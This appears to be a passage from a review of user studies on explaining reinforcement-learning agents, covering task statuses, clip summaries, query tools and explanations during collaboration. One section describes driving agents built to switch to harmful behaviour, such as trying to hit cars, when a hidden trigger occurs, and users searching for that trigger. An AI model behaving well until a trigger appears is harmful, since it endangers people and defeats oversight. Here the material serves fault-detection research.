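The task is probably the main reason. Checking a set of rules requires a person to consider every plan the rules permit, while reading a status involves only one episode. The scores of 45% and 65% are therefore weak evidence of whether people can read statuses. Tests in which people compare a formula with one trace are closer to reading a status. In those tests, trained students were nearly always right, and beginners were right about three quarters of the time.

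ASQ-IT also simplifies the task by restricting the form of a rule, so its users never see nested operators or brackets and can't accidentally leave out an "always". They also only had to recognise the right query among four, whereas participants in both studies by Greenman and colleagues had to produce translations from scratch, which leaves much more room for error. The difference between 90% in one study and about half in another therefore doesn't show that menus alone nearly double people's understanding.

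The effect of rule size is less clear. The formulas in Siu and colleagues' experiment contained 17 to 49 symbols, and those in Hurley and colleagues' experiment contained 43 to 97, while most of the Minecraft rules in the status demonstration fit on a short line. Neither experiment found a significant effect of length or nesting on accuracy, though the difficulty of the task may have hidden the expected effect. In Hurley and colleagues' experiment, 34% of the routes that participants drew without feedback broke the rules. This suggests that even a single route is hard to get right when the formula is long, though most of these participants had little experience with formal logic.

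### Rules in words, as trees or as formulas

Siu and colleagues also compared three ways of presenting the same rules, showing participants some as raw formulas, some as English text with one statement per line and nested parts indented, and some as decision trees. Participants tended to prefer the text, but the format made no significant difference to accuracy. This shows that users' preference for a format is weak evidence that it improves accuracy. It doesn't prove that the formats are equally good, since people who fail to consider every possible plan will fail in any format.

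The result for decision trees is the least applicable to Interactive RSA. A decision tree directs the reader from one condition to the next, whereas the trees in the published Interactive RSA figure split a rule into its parts and mark each with a status. Some participants found decision trees the easiest format, while others found them the hardest. A tree of parts might work better, but that would need its own test.

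For end users, text is still the sensible default, as long as it states what each operator requires instead of just naming it. "No wooden pickaxe until planks" is open to the most common misreading. "The agent must get planks, and must not make a wooden pickaxe before then" is longer but less likely to be misread that way. "If raining, stop" could become "if it is raining at step 0, the car must be stopped at step 0", which would also show the rule's author that an "always" is missing. For single labels, "no cobblestone at step 600" is clearer than "cobblestone: violated".

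Familiar words can also lead people to misread a rule. Siu and colleagues describe earlier research by Vinter and others in which computer scientists trained in another formal language tended to fall back on everyday reasoning when a formula mentioned real things. A user who knows that doors need keys may assume that a rule about a door requires a key, even when it doesn't. A designer can easily check the wording by showing people a sentence and a short episode and asking whether the episode fits the sentence. The episodes have to be chosen so that the likely readings give different answers. For the pickaxe rule, they should include one in which the agent never gets planks or a pickaxe.

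Formulas suit developers who use them regularly, but even they would benefit from seeing the relevant part of the run beside the status. Siu and colleagues recommend presenting rules with example runs, and a status display already has the run. It could show the step where a goal was met or a constraint was broken, so the reader can compare the rule with what happened.

The low scores for checking rules are a more serious problem for whoever decides which rules the display should track, because that person must consider all the episodes a rule would accept. The experiments suggest that she will tend to approve rules that are too weak. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) describes a method in which she labels individual episodes as acceptable or not and, where she can, answers questions in plain language, instead of writing or approving formulas.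 The program discards every candidate formula that contradicts a label. People judge single episodes more reliably than they judge rules, but one wrong label could eliminate the formula she wanted.

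## Experiments in finding an agent's faults by asking questions

A developer who reads statuses correctly still has to choose which moments to ask about, or let a program choose them. Several experiments compare ways of choosing moments, or compare a program's choices with the user's own. Participants saw clips, highlighted pictures or explanations of actions, but never a task status, so the results are better evidence about which moments to examine than about how useful a status would be at those moments.

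### Moments that matter to the agent

HIGHLIGHTS, a program by Dan Amir and Ofra Amir, builds a policy summary from moments at which the choice of action matters most. It uses the agent's Q-values, the Q function's estimates Q(s, a) of future reward after action a in state s. The importance of a state is the gap between its best and worst actions:

I(s) = max_a Q(s, a) − min_a Q(s, a).

Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) describe the procedure in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*. The program runs the agent through simulated episodes, computes the importance of each state and keeps the most important ones, each with the steps around it. In the original experiments, a summary had five clips of 40 steps, taken from 50 episodes. A later version, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, compares each new state with the most similar one already in the summary and replaces that one only if the new state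 is more important. This keeps the summary from filling with near-identical clips.

Amir and Amir tested the summaries on agents trained for different lengths of time on the game Ms. Pacman. In two experiments, one with 40 participants and one with 48, people watched summaries of two agents and chose the better player. They chose correctly significantly more often with either version of HIGHLIGHTS than with randomly picked clips.

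The formula doesn't work equally well everywhere. Huber and colleagues used a version of the game with nine actions, some of which overlap, such as "left" and "top left". Two of their three agents clearly avoided certain actions, so the lowest Q-value in a state could be little more than a guess. They therefore measured the gap between the best and second-best actions instead. Mishra, Soni and colleagues used the gap between the best action and the average of all actions in *Why?*.

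These choices can produce very different summaries. Suppose the four actions in a state have Q-values of 10, 9, 9 and −50. The original formula gives an importance of 60, because one action has a very low value. The gap to the second-best action is only 1, because the agent has three good options. The gap to the average is 15.5.

None of the three measures identifies the moments when a task's status changes. In the treasure game, an agent standing next to the key could move away and pick it up two steps later. If each step of delay reduces the value of a reward by 1%, this detour lowers the expected total by about 2%, so HIGHLIGHTS may well leave out the step at which "eventually has key" is satisfied. The measures also depend on the agent's estimates. If the agent hasn't learned that a situation is dangerous, all the actions in it may have similar Q-values, and the program will skip a moment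 that a developer urgently needs to see.

### Better clips and added highlighting

Huber and colleagues tested whether it helps to add saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the picture that contributed most to the agent's decision. They trained three Pacman agents. One had the ordinary rewards, one earned rewards only for eating power pills, and one received an extra penalty when a ghost caught it. The 133 participants, recruited online, saw either randomly picked clips or HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips, with or without saliency maps. They described each agent's strategy, selected up to three objects that mattered most to it, and chose which of two agents should play on their behalf.

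Among people who saw no saliency maps, those who watched HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips got an average of 2.1 of the three comparisons between agents right, and those who watched random clips got 1.63, barely more than the 1.5 expected from guessing. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV also helped people identify the objects that mattered, with or without saliency maps. The maps made no significant difference to scores on either task. The closest result to significance was a small improvement in comparing agents when the maps accompanied random clips (p = 0.062).

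A status, like a saliency map, adds information to a moment somebody has already chosen. The result is a reason not to assume that such additions help, but it is weak evidence against statuses in particular, because a viewer has to work out what a highlighted patch of the screen means, while "eventually door open: active" at least names a task. The effect of better clips probably applies more directly to statuses, since a status at an uninformative moment is likely to be as useless as a clip of one.

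### Good moments and bad moments

A summary that shows only important decisions can still be misleading. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Sequeira and Gervasio, 2020) defines several other reasons to include a moment.

| Element | Moments that it selects |
|---|---|
| Frequent or infrequent situations | states the agent visited most or least often |
| Certain or uncertain executions | states in which the agent nearly always took the same action, or spread its choices widely |
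| Maxima or minima | states with an expected reward at least as high, or at least as low, as that of every state observed to follow them |
| Sequence | a likely path from a minimum to a maximum |

They measure uncertainty by how evenly the agent's choices are spread over its N possible actions:

evenness = −Σ p(a) ln p(a) / ln N,

where p(a) is the proportion of visits on which the agent took action a. The result is 0 if it always took the same action and 1 if it took all of them equally often. An agent that divides its choices equally between two of four actions scores 0.5.

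Sequeira and Gervasio tested 11 kinds of summary with the game Frogger, in which a frog must cross a road and then a river to reach a lilypad. One agent was well tuned. Another could see cars from so far away that it became overcautious on the road. A third received a penalty of 10,000 for dying in the river, twice the reward for reaching a lilypad, so it never jumped onto the logs. The analysis covered 77 people, who believed they were watching human players. They judged where each player spent its time, where it needed practice, how far it could get and whether it needed help.

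No kind of summary gave an accurate impression of all three agents. When people saw only minima, they underrated the well-tuned agent and thought the water-fearing agent had much the same limitations as the others. Summaries of favourable moments hid weaknesses. Combining opposite extremes, such as frequent and infrequent situations, generally worked better. But a summary with one clip for each of six elements led to poor judgements and the lowest average confidence. Sequeira and Gervasio suggest that the variety confused people. The finding about confidence is tentative, because the differences across all 11 kinds of summary did not reach Sequeira and Gervasio's threshold for significance.

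The water-fearing agent had a serious fault and never got past the first level in 2,000 test games. Participants tended to think that it needed practice everywhere, when its real problem was crossing the river. However, a participant who correctly said that it should practise on the river would have been marked wrong, because the study measured how much practice the agent needed in a region by the number of times it died there. This agent never died in the river because it never went in.

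A status would probably help with a fault of this kind. It would show "eventually on a lilypad" as violated in every episode, so the developer would see at once what the agent was failing to do. With clips, the viewer has to notice what is missing. The status would not show that an excessive penalty was the cause, but the developer would know where to start looking.

### Hunting for a hidden trigger

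The second study of ASQ-IT, the system that finds clips matching a query from drop-down menus, compares moments chosen by a user with moments chosen by a program. Amitai and colleagues recruited 13 graduate students who had taken at least one course in AI or machine learning. Eight used ASQ-IT and five used HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. Ofra Amir helped to develop both systems, so they did not come from rival teams.

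The researchers built faulty agents for a driving simulator by joining two policies. The first policy drove normally until a certain situation occurred, and then the second took over. This imitates an agent that behaves well until it meets something for which its training did not prepare it. Each participant had three tasks:

- pick the trigger from four options for an agent that suddenly starts to favour the top lane;
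- watch two clips of another agent, which starts trying to hit other cars, and suggest what the trigger might be;
- test these suggestions with the assigned system and give a final answer.

In the last two tasks, the trigger was the agent's car being in lane 2 and above another car on the screen. ASQ-IT users received up to four clips per query, chosen at random from all that matched, and could ask for more. HIGHLIGHTS users could move back and forth through 40 clips ordered by importance.

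All eight ASQ-IT users solved the first task by querying the options, and six of them recognised the right one as soon as they queried it. The HIGHLIGHTS users had to wait for the options to appear. Most tried to match each clip to an option and largely chose the trigger they had seen most often. The paper doesn't report how many of them were right.

For the other tasks, an unrelated suggestion earned 0 points and a partly correct suggestion earned 1. Naming the exact trigger among several suggestions earned 2, and naming it alone earned 3.

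| | ASQ-IT (8 people) | HIGHLIGHTS (5 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score before testing | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Average score for the final answer | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| Exact trigger as the final answer | 4 people | 1 person |
| Came up with a new suggestion during testing | 6 people | 1 person |
| Average number of clips watched during testing | 30 | 47 |

One ASQ-IT user suspected that the agent's fault came from being in "lane 2 and above a car" or simply "above a car", and tested both ideas. The user first asked for clips that began with both conditions, and saw the agent lose control. The next query left out the lane, but most of the clips still showed lane 2, so the user restricted the search to other lanes. A final query tested lane 2 without the other car. These queries isolated each condition in turn, as in a well-designed experiment. The process took about eight minutes, with seven queries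 and 28 clips.

HIGHLIGHTS offered no way to do this. Four of its five users said they had difficulty confirming or ruling out their ideas. Three abandoned the exact trigger for a more general answer that was only partly right. One pointed out that even 100 more clips of the same behaviour would not help, because the user needed a clip that could prove the idea wrong.

Participants also rated their confidence from 1 to 7. The researchers judged that six of the eight ASQ-IT users and four of the five HIGHLIGHTS users adjusted their confidence sensibly. Of those six ASQ-IT users, two became more confident and four became less confident. Another ASQ-IT user became more confident in an answer that was only partly right. Three of the HIGHLIGHTS users became less confident because they had not seen the clips they needed. Sessions lasted 45 minutes on average, but the paper doesn't compare the two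 groups' times, so it gives no evidence that asking questions is faster.

### What thirteen people can show

The success rates alone, four of eight users with ASQ-IT and one of five with HIGHLIGHTS, are weak evidence that ASQ-IT is better. If the two systems were equally good, ASQ-IT would do at least this well about three times in ten. The change in scores looks more convincing. Between their first suggestions and their final answer, ASQ-IT users gained an average of 0.9 points and HIGHLIGHTS users lost an average of 0.6. If we randomly reassigned the 13 people to the two groups, a difference this large in either direction would arise only about one time in 20.

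But the scoring exaggerates the contrast. A participant could earn 2 points at first by including the exact trigger in a list, but the final answer had to be a single trigger, so nobody could end on 2. Three of the five HIGHLIGHTS users began with 2 points, compared with one of the eight ASQ-IT users. Some of the HIGHLIGHTS group's decline therefore comes from having to choose one trigger, and its higher starting score left less room for improvement.

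The paper's first author also conducted all the interviews. Amitai and colleagues argue that any influence from this was the same for both groups, but that is hard to guarantee when the interviewer knows which system each person is using and helped build one of them. The observations are still a valuable record of what people do when they control the search, and they show that graduate students can use temporal queries to run small experiments on an agent. Researchers would need a much larger study to establish how many more faults people find this way.

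The menus also gave ASQ-IT users an advantage they might not have with a real fault, because the menus included both of the trigger's conditions. Three ASQ-IT users considered other explanations, such as the agent's speed, which the menus did not include. If speed had been the trigger, no query could have tested it directly. Task statuses have the same weakness, because a rule can refer only to events for which somebody has written a label.

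### From matching clips to statuses

The participant who tested the trigger carefully had earlier misunderstood what a query does. During the first task, this person added lane 1 as the end of the clip to see whether the agent would get there or crash. The interviewer had to explain that ASQ-IT only finds clips that match the query. It doesn't give the agent instructions, so it can't show the agent failing to follow them.

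A status handles this case better. "Eventually lane 1" is violated in any episode where the agent never reaches lane 1, so a developer can find failures as well as successes.

However, a status at one moment of one episode can't establish what triggers a fault. To find the trigger, a developer has to compare many episodes, as Brindise and colleagues did when they counted how often their Treasure Hunt agent got from the key to the door. Here she could use the rule "always, if in lane 2 and above a car, then eventually a collision", count only the episodes in which the condition arises, and compare their collision rate with the rates for lane 2 alone and for being above a car in other lanes. This would be the same kind of test as the ASQ-IT user's, but based on counts instead of impressions from a few clips. Nobody has yet tested whether developers would think of this test or find it easier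 than watching the clips.

### What people want to look at

When people are free to choose, they seem to prefer moments when a wrong action could have serious consequences, much like those HIGHLIGHTS selects. In the first ASQ-IT study, laypeople said they would like to see how the car reacted to obstacles, merging lanes, emergency vehicles and other cars that braked or accelerated suddenly. Two of the ten students who tested the interface by Mishra and colleagues particularly liked that it ranked states by how much the action mattered.

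Developers who suspect a specific fault may also need to see the agent's ordinary behaviour. The ASQ-IT user who isolated the trigger suggested watching random clips to learn what normal driving looked like. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell whether the agent's behaviour has changed.

A program's selection can also help people form an initial suspicion. Four of the five HIGHLIGHTS users included the exact trigger among their first suggestions, compared with two of the eight ASQ-IT users. The groups are too small to rule out chance, and both had just watched the same two clips of the faulty agent. Still, Amitai and colleagues suggest starting with a summary and then using queries to investigate. A status display could similarly give users a starting point by listing the steps at which a rule is triggered, satisfied or broken.

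### Pausing to ask about an action

An interface by Cruz and Igarashi (2021) is the closest to a status query in how people use it. According to Amitai and colleagues, the user watches a long video of the agent, pauses it at any time step and asks about the agent's choice of action in that state. The user chooses a moment, as in Interactive RSA, but the answer is about the action, not the progress of a task.

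Amitai and colleagues point out that the user may have to scan the entire video to find a moment worth asking about. They suggest using ASQ-IT to find relevant stretches and the pausing interface to ask about particular decisions in them. A developer who uses status queries may also have to scan the entire video to find a moment worth asking about.

PolicyExplainer, the interface by Mishra and colleagues, answers three kinds of question about a state or an action. It trains a decision tree to reproduce the agent's choice of action from features of the state, then uses the tree to produce its answers. In the paper's examples, the tree matches the policy at least 99% of the time.

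- For "why this action?", it lists the conditions on the path that leads from the top of the tree to the action.
- For "why not that action?", it finds the most similar state in which the agent would take the other action, and shows the conditions for both.
- For "when this action?", it gives the conditions for up to three branches that cover the most states in which the agent takes the action.

In one example, a warehouse robot can carry two boxes but, because of how the researchers trained it, never picks up a second one before delivering the first. A user sees the robot pass a box and asks why it moved east instead of picking the box up. The answer shows that the robot picks up a box when it has room for two but moves on when it has room for only one. A "when" question confirms that the robot generally behaves this way.

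This describes the fault well but doesn't give its cause. The "why" answer gives the conditions under which the agent acts in a certain way, and those conditions come from the tree, which may calculate the same actions differently from the agent. A status answer would complement the "why" answer. It would show "eventually both boxes delivered" as satisfied, because the robot does finish the job, so a developer who checked only for completion would miss the inefficiency. Catching it would require a rule about carrying two boxes at once.

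### How people used PolicyExplainer

Ten computer science graduate students with little or no experience of reinforcement learning compared PolicyExplainer with a system that answered in text. They read explanations of a simulated taxi's actions and said when they thought they had understood them. "Why" questions took an average of 40 seconds with PolicyExplainer and 98 seconds with text. "Why not" questions took 59 and 87 seconds, and "when" questions took 56 seconds with both. The averages for text leave out several trials in which participants gave up, so they probably understate how hard the text explanations were to understand.

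Participants interpreted every explanation correctly in the trials they completed, so the two systems differed in speed and effort rather than accuracy. The students also found PolicyExplainer easier to understand and less tiring, and trusted the agent's decisions more with it. For understanding and effort, the statistics imply that every rating for PolicyExplainer was better than every rating for text. The text came from a method that lists every condition under which an action occurs, which can produce very long sentences, so the result supports brevity as much as pictures. This matters for Interactive RSA because its answers at full depth are long lists.

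The students then explored the agents freely for ten minutes. All ten considered the warehouse robot the most interesting, and one singled out the "why not" question as useful. But nobody scored whether they discovered the robot's odd habit or timed how long it took, and the students did not have the text system for comparison. Three HIV researchers also liked PolicyExplainer when they tried it on an agent that recommends drugs, and two said the questions helped them consider alternatives. Their comments are encouraging but do not measure fault-finding either.

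Alongside an explanation, PolicyExplainer can name a subgoal that the action serves, such as picking up the passenger. This is close to a task status. All ten students found the subgoals helpful, together with pictures of the state and of the agent's path. One said that a subgoal showed what the robot was "trying to achieve" and was easy to check against the path. This is the most direct sign in these experiments that people welcome information about tasks alongside an explanation of an action. However, it is only the students' opinion of several features at once, and naming a subgoal makes a claim about the agent's purpose, which reporting a status does not.

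### Expected rewards, step by step

Temporal reward decomposition shows what rewards an agent expects and when. The doctoral thesis *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents’ Decision-Making* (Towers, 2025) illustrates the need for it with a drone that can follow one of two paths. One path has four coins worth 1 point each, at successive steps, and the other has a treasure chest worth 4 points at the end. Future rewards lose 5% of their value with each step, so the Q-values are 3.52 for the coins and 3.26 for the chest. These similar totals don't show that one path gives several small rewards along the way and the other gives a single large reward at the end.

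The method replaces the single Q-value with a list. For the next N steps, the entry for i steps ahead is

E[γ^i R_{t+i}],

the expected reward at that step, reduced by the discount factor γ once for each step of delay. A last entry contains the sum of everything later. The expected value of a sum equals the sum of the expected values, so the entries always add up to the ordinary Q-value. For the coins, the list is 0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81, and for the chest it is 0, 0, 0, 0, 3.26. Towers retrained existing Atari agents to produce such lists, with little effect on how well they played.

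In the treasure game, this could provide some of the information that a status lacks. Suppose the agent has the key and needs four steps to open the door and six to reach the chest. With the same discount factor, an agent that fully expects to do both should show about 41 points at four steps ahead and 74 at six. If the first figure is only 20, the agent may expect to open the door only half the time. If the list contains only zeros, the agent does not expect to earn the reward for the door, even if the status of "eventually door open" is active. These estimates come from the agent, not from a person as the rule does, but they can be wrong, and in a more complicated game the points might come from something else.

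Some evidence suggests that breaking down expected rewards helps people understand an agent. Huber and colleagues cite an experiment by Anderson and others in which people described an agent's strategy significantly better when they saw its expected reward split into components. But those components were sources of reward, not time steps.

### Two surveys on explanations of the future

In the first survey in the thesis, which didn't test reward decomposition, 26 student volunteers rated explanations of individual moments in three Atari games. Towers had developed three kinds of video explanation. The simplest finds the most similar moments in a collection of 60,000 recorded steps and shows what the agent did next. The second shows a recorded example of the skill that the agent appears to be using, and the third adds a short, human-written description of the skill. Their average ratings were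 3.5, 3.3 and 4.0 out of 5, compared with 2.5 for two kinds of saliency map.

These ratings illustrate why preferences are weak evidence. A program had divided the agent's behaviour into skills, and Towers checked whether the examples of each skill resembled one another. In one game, examples of the same skill were clearly more alike than examples of different skills when a person had labelled the skills, but mostly not when the program had. People preferred the skill videos to saliency maps even though the skills may not have been coherent. Towers acknowledges that the survey collected only opinions and cannot show that the explanations worked. The increase from 3.3 to 4.0 also came from words that a person had written, much like the remarks in the published Minecraft figure.

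In the second survey, 100 participants did a task with right and wrong answers. They saw explanations of decisions by Ms. Pacman agents and had to identify each agent's goal, with a 25% chance of guessing correctly. Two of the explanations concerned the future: the video of what followed similar moments, and a language model's summary of the decomposed rewards in ordinary language. The other two were a saliency map and a description of the best action. Towers found that the explanations about the future were significantly more effective for identifying the goal, and that people preferred them.

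This is stronger evidence than a rating, but the task may suit reward decomposition unusually well. If the agents' goals differ in which objects earn points, a summary of the points an agent expects comes close to stating its goal. The survey's participants also had to infer an unknown goal from the agent's decisions, while someone who asks for a status starts with a rule that is already written. A developer who suspects that an agent has learned the wrong goal would therefore do better to start with its expected rewards or its behaviour in similar moments. An agent that cares only about cherries may still eat a power pill on the way, which would satisfy "eventually power pill".

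## Experiments with end users who get explanations during a task

End users have to read explanations while the task goes on, unlike a developer, who can pause a recording to look for a fault. The explanations may help users understand the agent better but also slow them down. Users may also come to trust the agent more than they should. Researchers therefore need to measure understanding, trust, satisfaction and performance separately, preferably in the same people.

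No experiment so far appears to have shown end users the status of a temporal rule while they worked. Two came close by displaying short phrases about what the agent was doing. The researchers call these phrases "status" explanations, but a phrase such as "Mine Andesite Stone" names the agent's current action, whereas a status in RSA or LPT gives the current state of a requirement.

### Building a house in Minecraft

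In *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues asked people to build a Minecraft house from 89 objects, such as planks, stone blocks and doors, with an agent's help. The agent gathered materials, crafted tools and planks, and left its surplus in a shared chest, but only the person could build. The agent did not use reinforcement learning; it chose its actions using small decision trees that the researchers had designed by hand.

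Participants could always see the agent's view of the game beside their own. The experiments compared three versions of the screen:

- one with no information about how the agent made decisions;
- one with a short phrase for the agent's current action, such as "Craft Sticks";
- one with the agent's whole decision tree, in which the path to the current action was highlighted.

In the first experiment, 48 people watched about ten minutes of play with each version. Every two minutes the game stopped and they answered multiple-choice questions about the current situation, the agent's decision-making and its future behaviour. In the second, 30 people with at least 20 hours of Minecraft experience built the house once with each version. They believed they were working with three different agents, although the program was the same each time.

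These 30 people had first built the house alone. Their times fell into two clusters, so the researchers classed the 17 faster builders as experts and the 13 slower ones as novices.

| Compared with no explanation | Short phrase | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the current situation | no significant difference | no significant difference |
| Understanding of the agent's decision-making | better | better, also than with the phrase |
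| Prediction of the agent's behaviour | no significant difference | better |
| Building time, novices | faster | no benefit, and slower than with the phrase |
| Building time, experts | slower (both kinds of explanation combined) | slower (both kinds combined) |
| Felt closeness to the agent | higher | higher |
| Perceived intelligence of the agent | no significant difference | higher |
| Rated workload | no significant difference | no significant difference |

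The display that taught viewers the most did not help anyone build faster. Novices did best with the phrase, perhaps because they could read it quickly and learn what the agent was about to supply. Satisfaction ratings followed a different pattern from both learning and speed. Experts and novices gave similar ratings, which favoured the decision tree, even though explanations slowed the experts down. A designer who relied on these ratings would probably have chosen the wrong display for both groups.

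Paleja and colleagues think that the tree overloaded novices and that explanations distracted experts, who already knew roughly what to expect. Experts were also slower when the screen included the agent's guess about what they were doing, which fits this account. The workload ratings do not support that account, since they did not differ significantly between the displays. People may not have noticed the extra effort, or something else may have slowed them down.

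The results for novices and experts are also less certain than those for understanding. The researchers divided the participants after finding the two clusters in their data, and both groups were small. The test for experts combined the phrase with the tree, so it does not show that a short phrase alone slows experts down.

The phrase did not improve knowledge of the current situation, even though it directly answered the question of what the robot was doing. Participants could usually see that answer on the agent's screen. Most of the other questions in this group asked how much wood or stone somebody had, or how many blocks were already in place. A task status could have helped with some of these. For example, participants could have told from the status of "Eventually 16 andesite blocks on the house" whether that part was finished, without counting the blocks.

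### Messages from a trained agent

Fernandes and Sardinha (2026), in *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*, used an agent that had learned its behaviour. Their 38 participants played Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and serve onion soup in a shared kitchen. At every time step, the agent's high-level policy chose one of twelve subtasks, such as "pick up onion from dispenser", and a low-level policy carried it out. The messages named the chosen subtask, so they described a choice that guided the agent's actions.

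In a pilot with eight students, the agent produced a message at every step. The high-level policy changed its choice so often that the students couldn't keep up. In the final version, the agent gave a message only if it had switched subtasks, it had walked a certain distance, the person was in its way, or the subtask was essential for the soup. At least six seconds had to pass between messages. Participants played four rounds of 80 seconds each, with written messages, spoken messages or none.

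| | No messages (14 people) | Text (14) | Speech (10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 125 | 113 | 116 |
| Average improvement per round | 4.6 | 8.0 | 11.2 |
| Felt bond with the agent, from 1 to 7 | 4.65 | 4.26 | 3.23 |

The differences in score and improvement were not statistically significant, and the experiment was too small to reliably detect anything but large effects. Fernandes and Sardinha suggest that the messages might help people adapt to the agent faster. But the people who got messages may have improved faster only because the messages had held them back at first. If scores rose in a straight line, the averages imply that these people started about 18 points behind the others and finished about 4 points behind.

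Speech significantly reduced the bond participants felt with the agent, but text did not. Fernandes and Sardinha argue that this happened because a spoken "I'm going to serve soup" sounds like a promise, but the agent could choose something else at the next time step. One participant who read the messages noticed that the agent kept announcing one thing and doing another. Others who were shown text didn't notice the messages until late in the experiment, which may partly explain why text didn't reduce the bond. The quality of the computer voice also varied between browsers and may have lowered the ratings.

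In the Minecraft experiment, by contrast, explanations made people feel closer to the agent. That agent finished each action before choosing another, so its phrase generally stayed true long enough to be useful. This could explain part of the difference, although the games and displays differed in many other ways.

A task status would avoid such broken promises, because it doesn't describe what the agent intends to do. But participants in the Overcooked experiment wanted the agent to tell them what it would do after its current subtask and to respond to their mistakes, and a list of statuses would do neither.

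### Notifications in an automated car

*The value of real-time automated explanations in stochastic planning* (Goldman, Bustin and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 800 people experienced simulated automated driving online. A planner, a program that chooses manoeuvres when the outcome is uncertain, controlled the car. Another program turned parts of the planner's reasoning into notifications in real time. The comparison group saw only the car's dynamic display.

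Participants who received notifications felt they misunderstood the car significantly less. Self-rated understanding also increased among people who had used driver-assistance systems, and among people without this experience whose initial trust in such systems was not negative. Trust increased in a narrower set of participants, including people over 60 who had experience with driver assistance and no negative attitude towards it.

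For many participants, the notifications improved understanding without increasing trust. Someone who understands a car better may find good reasons to be wary of it, so this need not be a failure. However, the study measured how well people thought they understood the car, so it does not show that they could predict when it would make a mistake. The narrow result for trust also needs confirmation, because comparing more subgroups makes it more likely that researchers will find a difference by chance.

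The notifications gave reasons, which seem to suit passengers. *Human-Centric explanations for users in automated Vehicles*, a review of 59 articles, concludes that explaining a car's reasoning works better than describing its actions. It also recommends explaining before the car acts, though it adds that the best timing needs more research. A status does not give the agent's reasons or advance notice of its actions.

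Passengers may not need much information. In *Effects of Auditory Information for People With Visual Impairments* (2026), sighted and visually impaired participants rated their trust in an automated vehicle that gave low, medium or high amounts of spoken information. The average rating rose from 3.10 with the low amount to 3.97 with the medium amount, but did not rise further with the high amount (3.94). *Effects of Uncertain Trajectory Prediction Visualization in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Colley, Speidel and colleagues, 2023) found that trust increased when people could see the car's planned path. These increases don't show that the trust was justified, because information can also raise trust in a car that drives badly.

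### When people want an explanation

People mainly want a robot to explain itself when something unexpected happens. In *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025), a survey about robots in the home, participants wanted explanations for actions that surprised them and preferred concise ones that stated what the robot intended. In *When Do People Want an Explanation from a Robot?*, 186 people watched 16 videos, ranging from successful interactions to robot errors. A later summary of the same research programme, *When, What, and How to Explain?*, lists errors, inabilities and uncertain decisions as situations that call for an explanation.

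*Reasons People Want Explanations After Unrecoverable Pre-Handover Failures* (2020) showed 372 participants a robot that was supposed to hand over a cup but couldn't get hold of it. The robot's movements made the problem clearer in some versions than in others, but participants thought it should explain itself in all of them. They wanted to know why it had failed and, if it kept moving its arm, what it was trying to do. If it did nothing, they wanted to know about its earlier behaviour.

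A status could answer only part of this. It could show that the robot had not yet picked up the cup, but not that the cup was out of reach.

These surveys probably overstate how many explanations a busy user would welcome, because participants who watch videos have no other task for an explanation to interrupt. Fernandes and Sardinha describe an experiment by Zhang and others in which a person secretly played the AI teammate. People preferred a teammate that offered information unasked, but too many messages distracted them, particularly once the team had settled into a routine. This suggests that an agent should volunteer more information at the start of a collaboration than later.

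A sensible compromise for status displays would be to report broken rules at once and the rest only on request. LPT could signal broken constraints, but a goal such as "eventually cup delivered" would also need a deadline or a prediction.

### Asking for advice or getting it unasked

People couldn't ask for explanations in the Minecraft and Overcooked experiments, so those experiments don't measure how often a busy user would ask. The best evidence on asking comes from decision support, where an AI recommends an answer and a person decides. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* describes a 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues on ways to make people think before they accept such recommendations. The experiment used a simulated AI, set to be right 75% of the time, rather than a reinforcement learning agent.

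The 199 people in the analysis looked at pictures of meals and had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with a similar-tasting one that had little. Some worked without the AI. Others saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately, in some cases with a warning when the AI was uncertain. In three further versions, people had to click a button to see the advice, give their own answer before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds for it. The researchers analyzed these three versions together.

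| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Advice on request, after an answer or after a wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Trust, from 1 to 5 | – | 3.91 | 3.72 |
| Mental demand, from 1 to 5 | 3.66 | 2.86 | 2.84 |

When the AI was wrong, people who saw its advice immediately did far worse than people who had no AI. The three obstacles reduced this over-reliance but did not eliminate it. They made no significant difference to overall accuracy, trust or mental demand, but people found the versions with obstacles more complex. Among the versions with an AI, people tended to handle the AI's mistakes best in those they trusted and liked least.

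The results did not differ significantly between the three obstacles, so they are no evidence that asking works better than waiting. When the AI was wrong, the obstacles helped people find the right ingredient whether or not they generally enjoyed hard thinking, but they significantly increased the number of people who got the whole answer right only among those who enjoyed it.

The result applies only loosely to agents. The button hid the recommendation as well as the explanation, whereas an agent keeps acting whether or not anyone asks for its status. People over-rely on an agent when they fail to step in as it is about to make a mistake. The set-up in *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator* (2025) would be suitable for testing this. A person sees selected examples of a reinforcement learning agent's behaviour, then watches it act and can take over for a fixed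 number of steps. Replacing the examples with statuses would show whether people who receive them intervene at better moments or just less often.

Leaving something out of an explanation can also make people more careful. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports two studies, with 264 and 210 people, in which participants looked for the shortest path through a network or corrected mistakes in a text. They received a suggested solution with a full explanation, a partial explanation or none. Partial explanations reduced over-reliance on incorrect suggestions. This result does not necessarily extend to a brief status, because a partial explanation leaves the user with something to work out, while "satisfied" sounds final and may discourage her from checking.

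### The effort of reading

Explanations can reduce a user's workload or add to it. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), they significantly reduced mental demand and effort for people working with a program that searches for good settings, though that program was not a reinforcement learning agent. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026), 16 people tried an extra interface while waiting for an AI agent. Their median rating of mental demand rose from 2.5 to 5 out of 7, and their understanding did not improve significantly.

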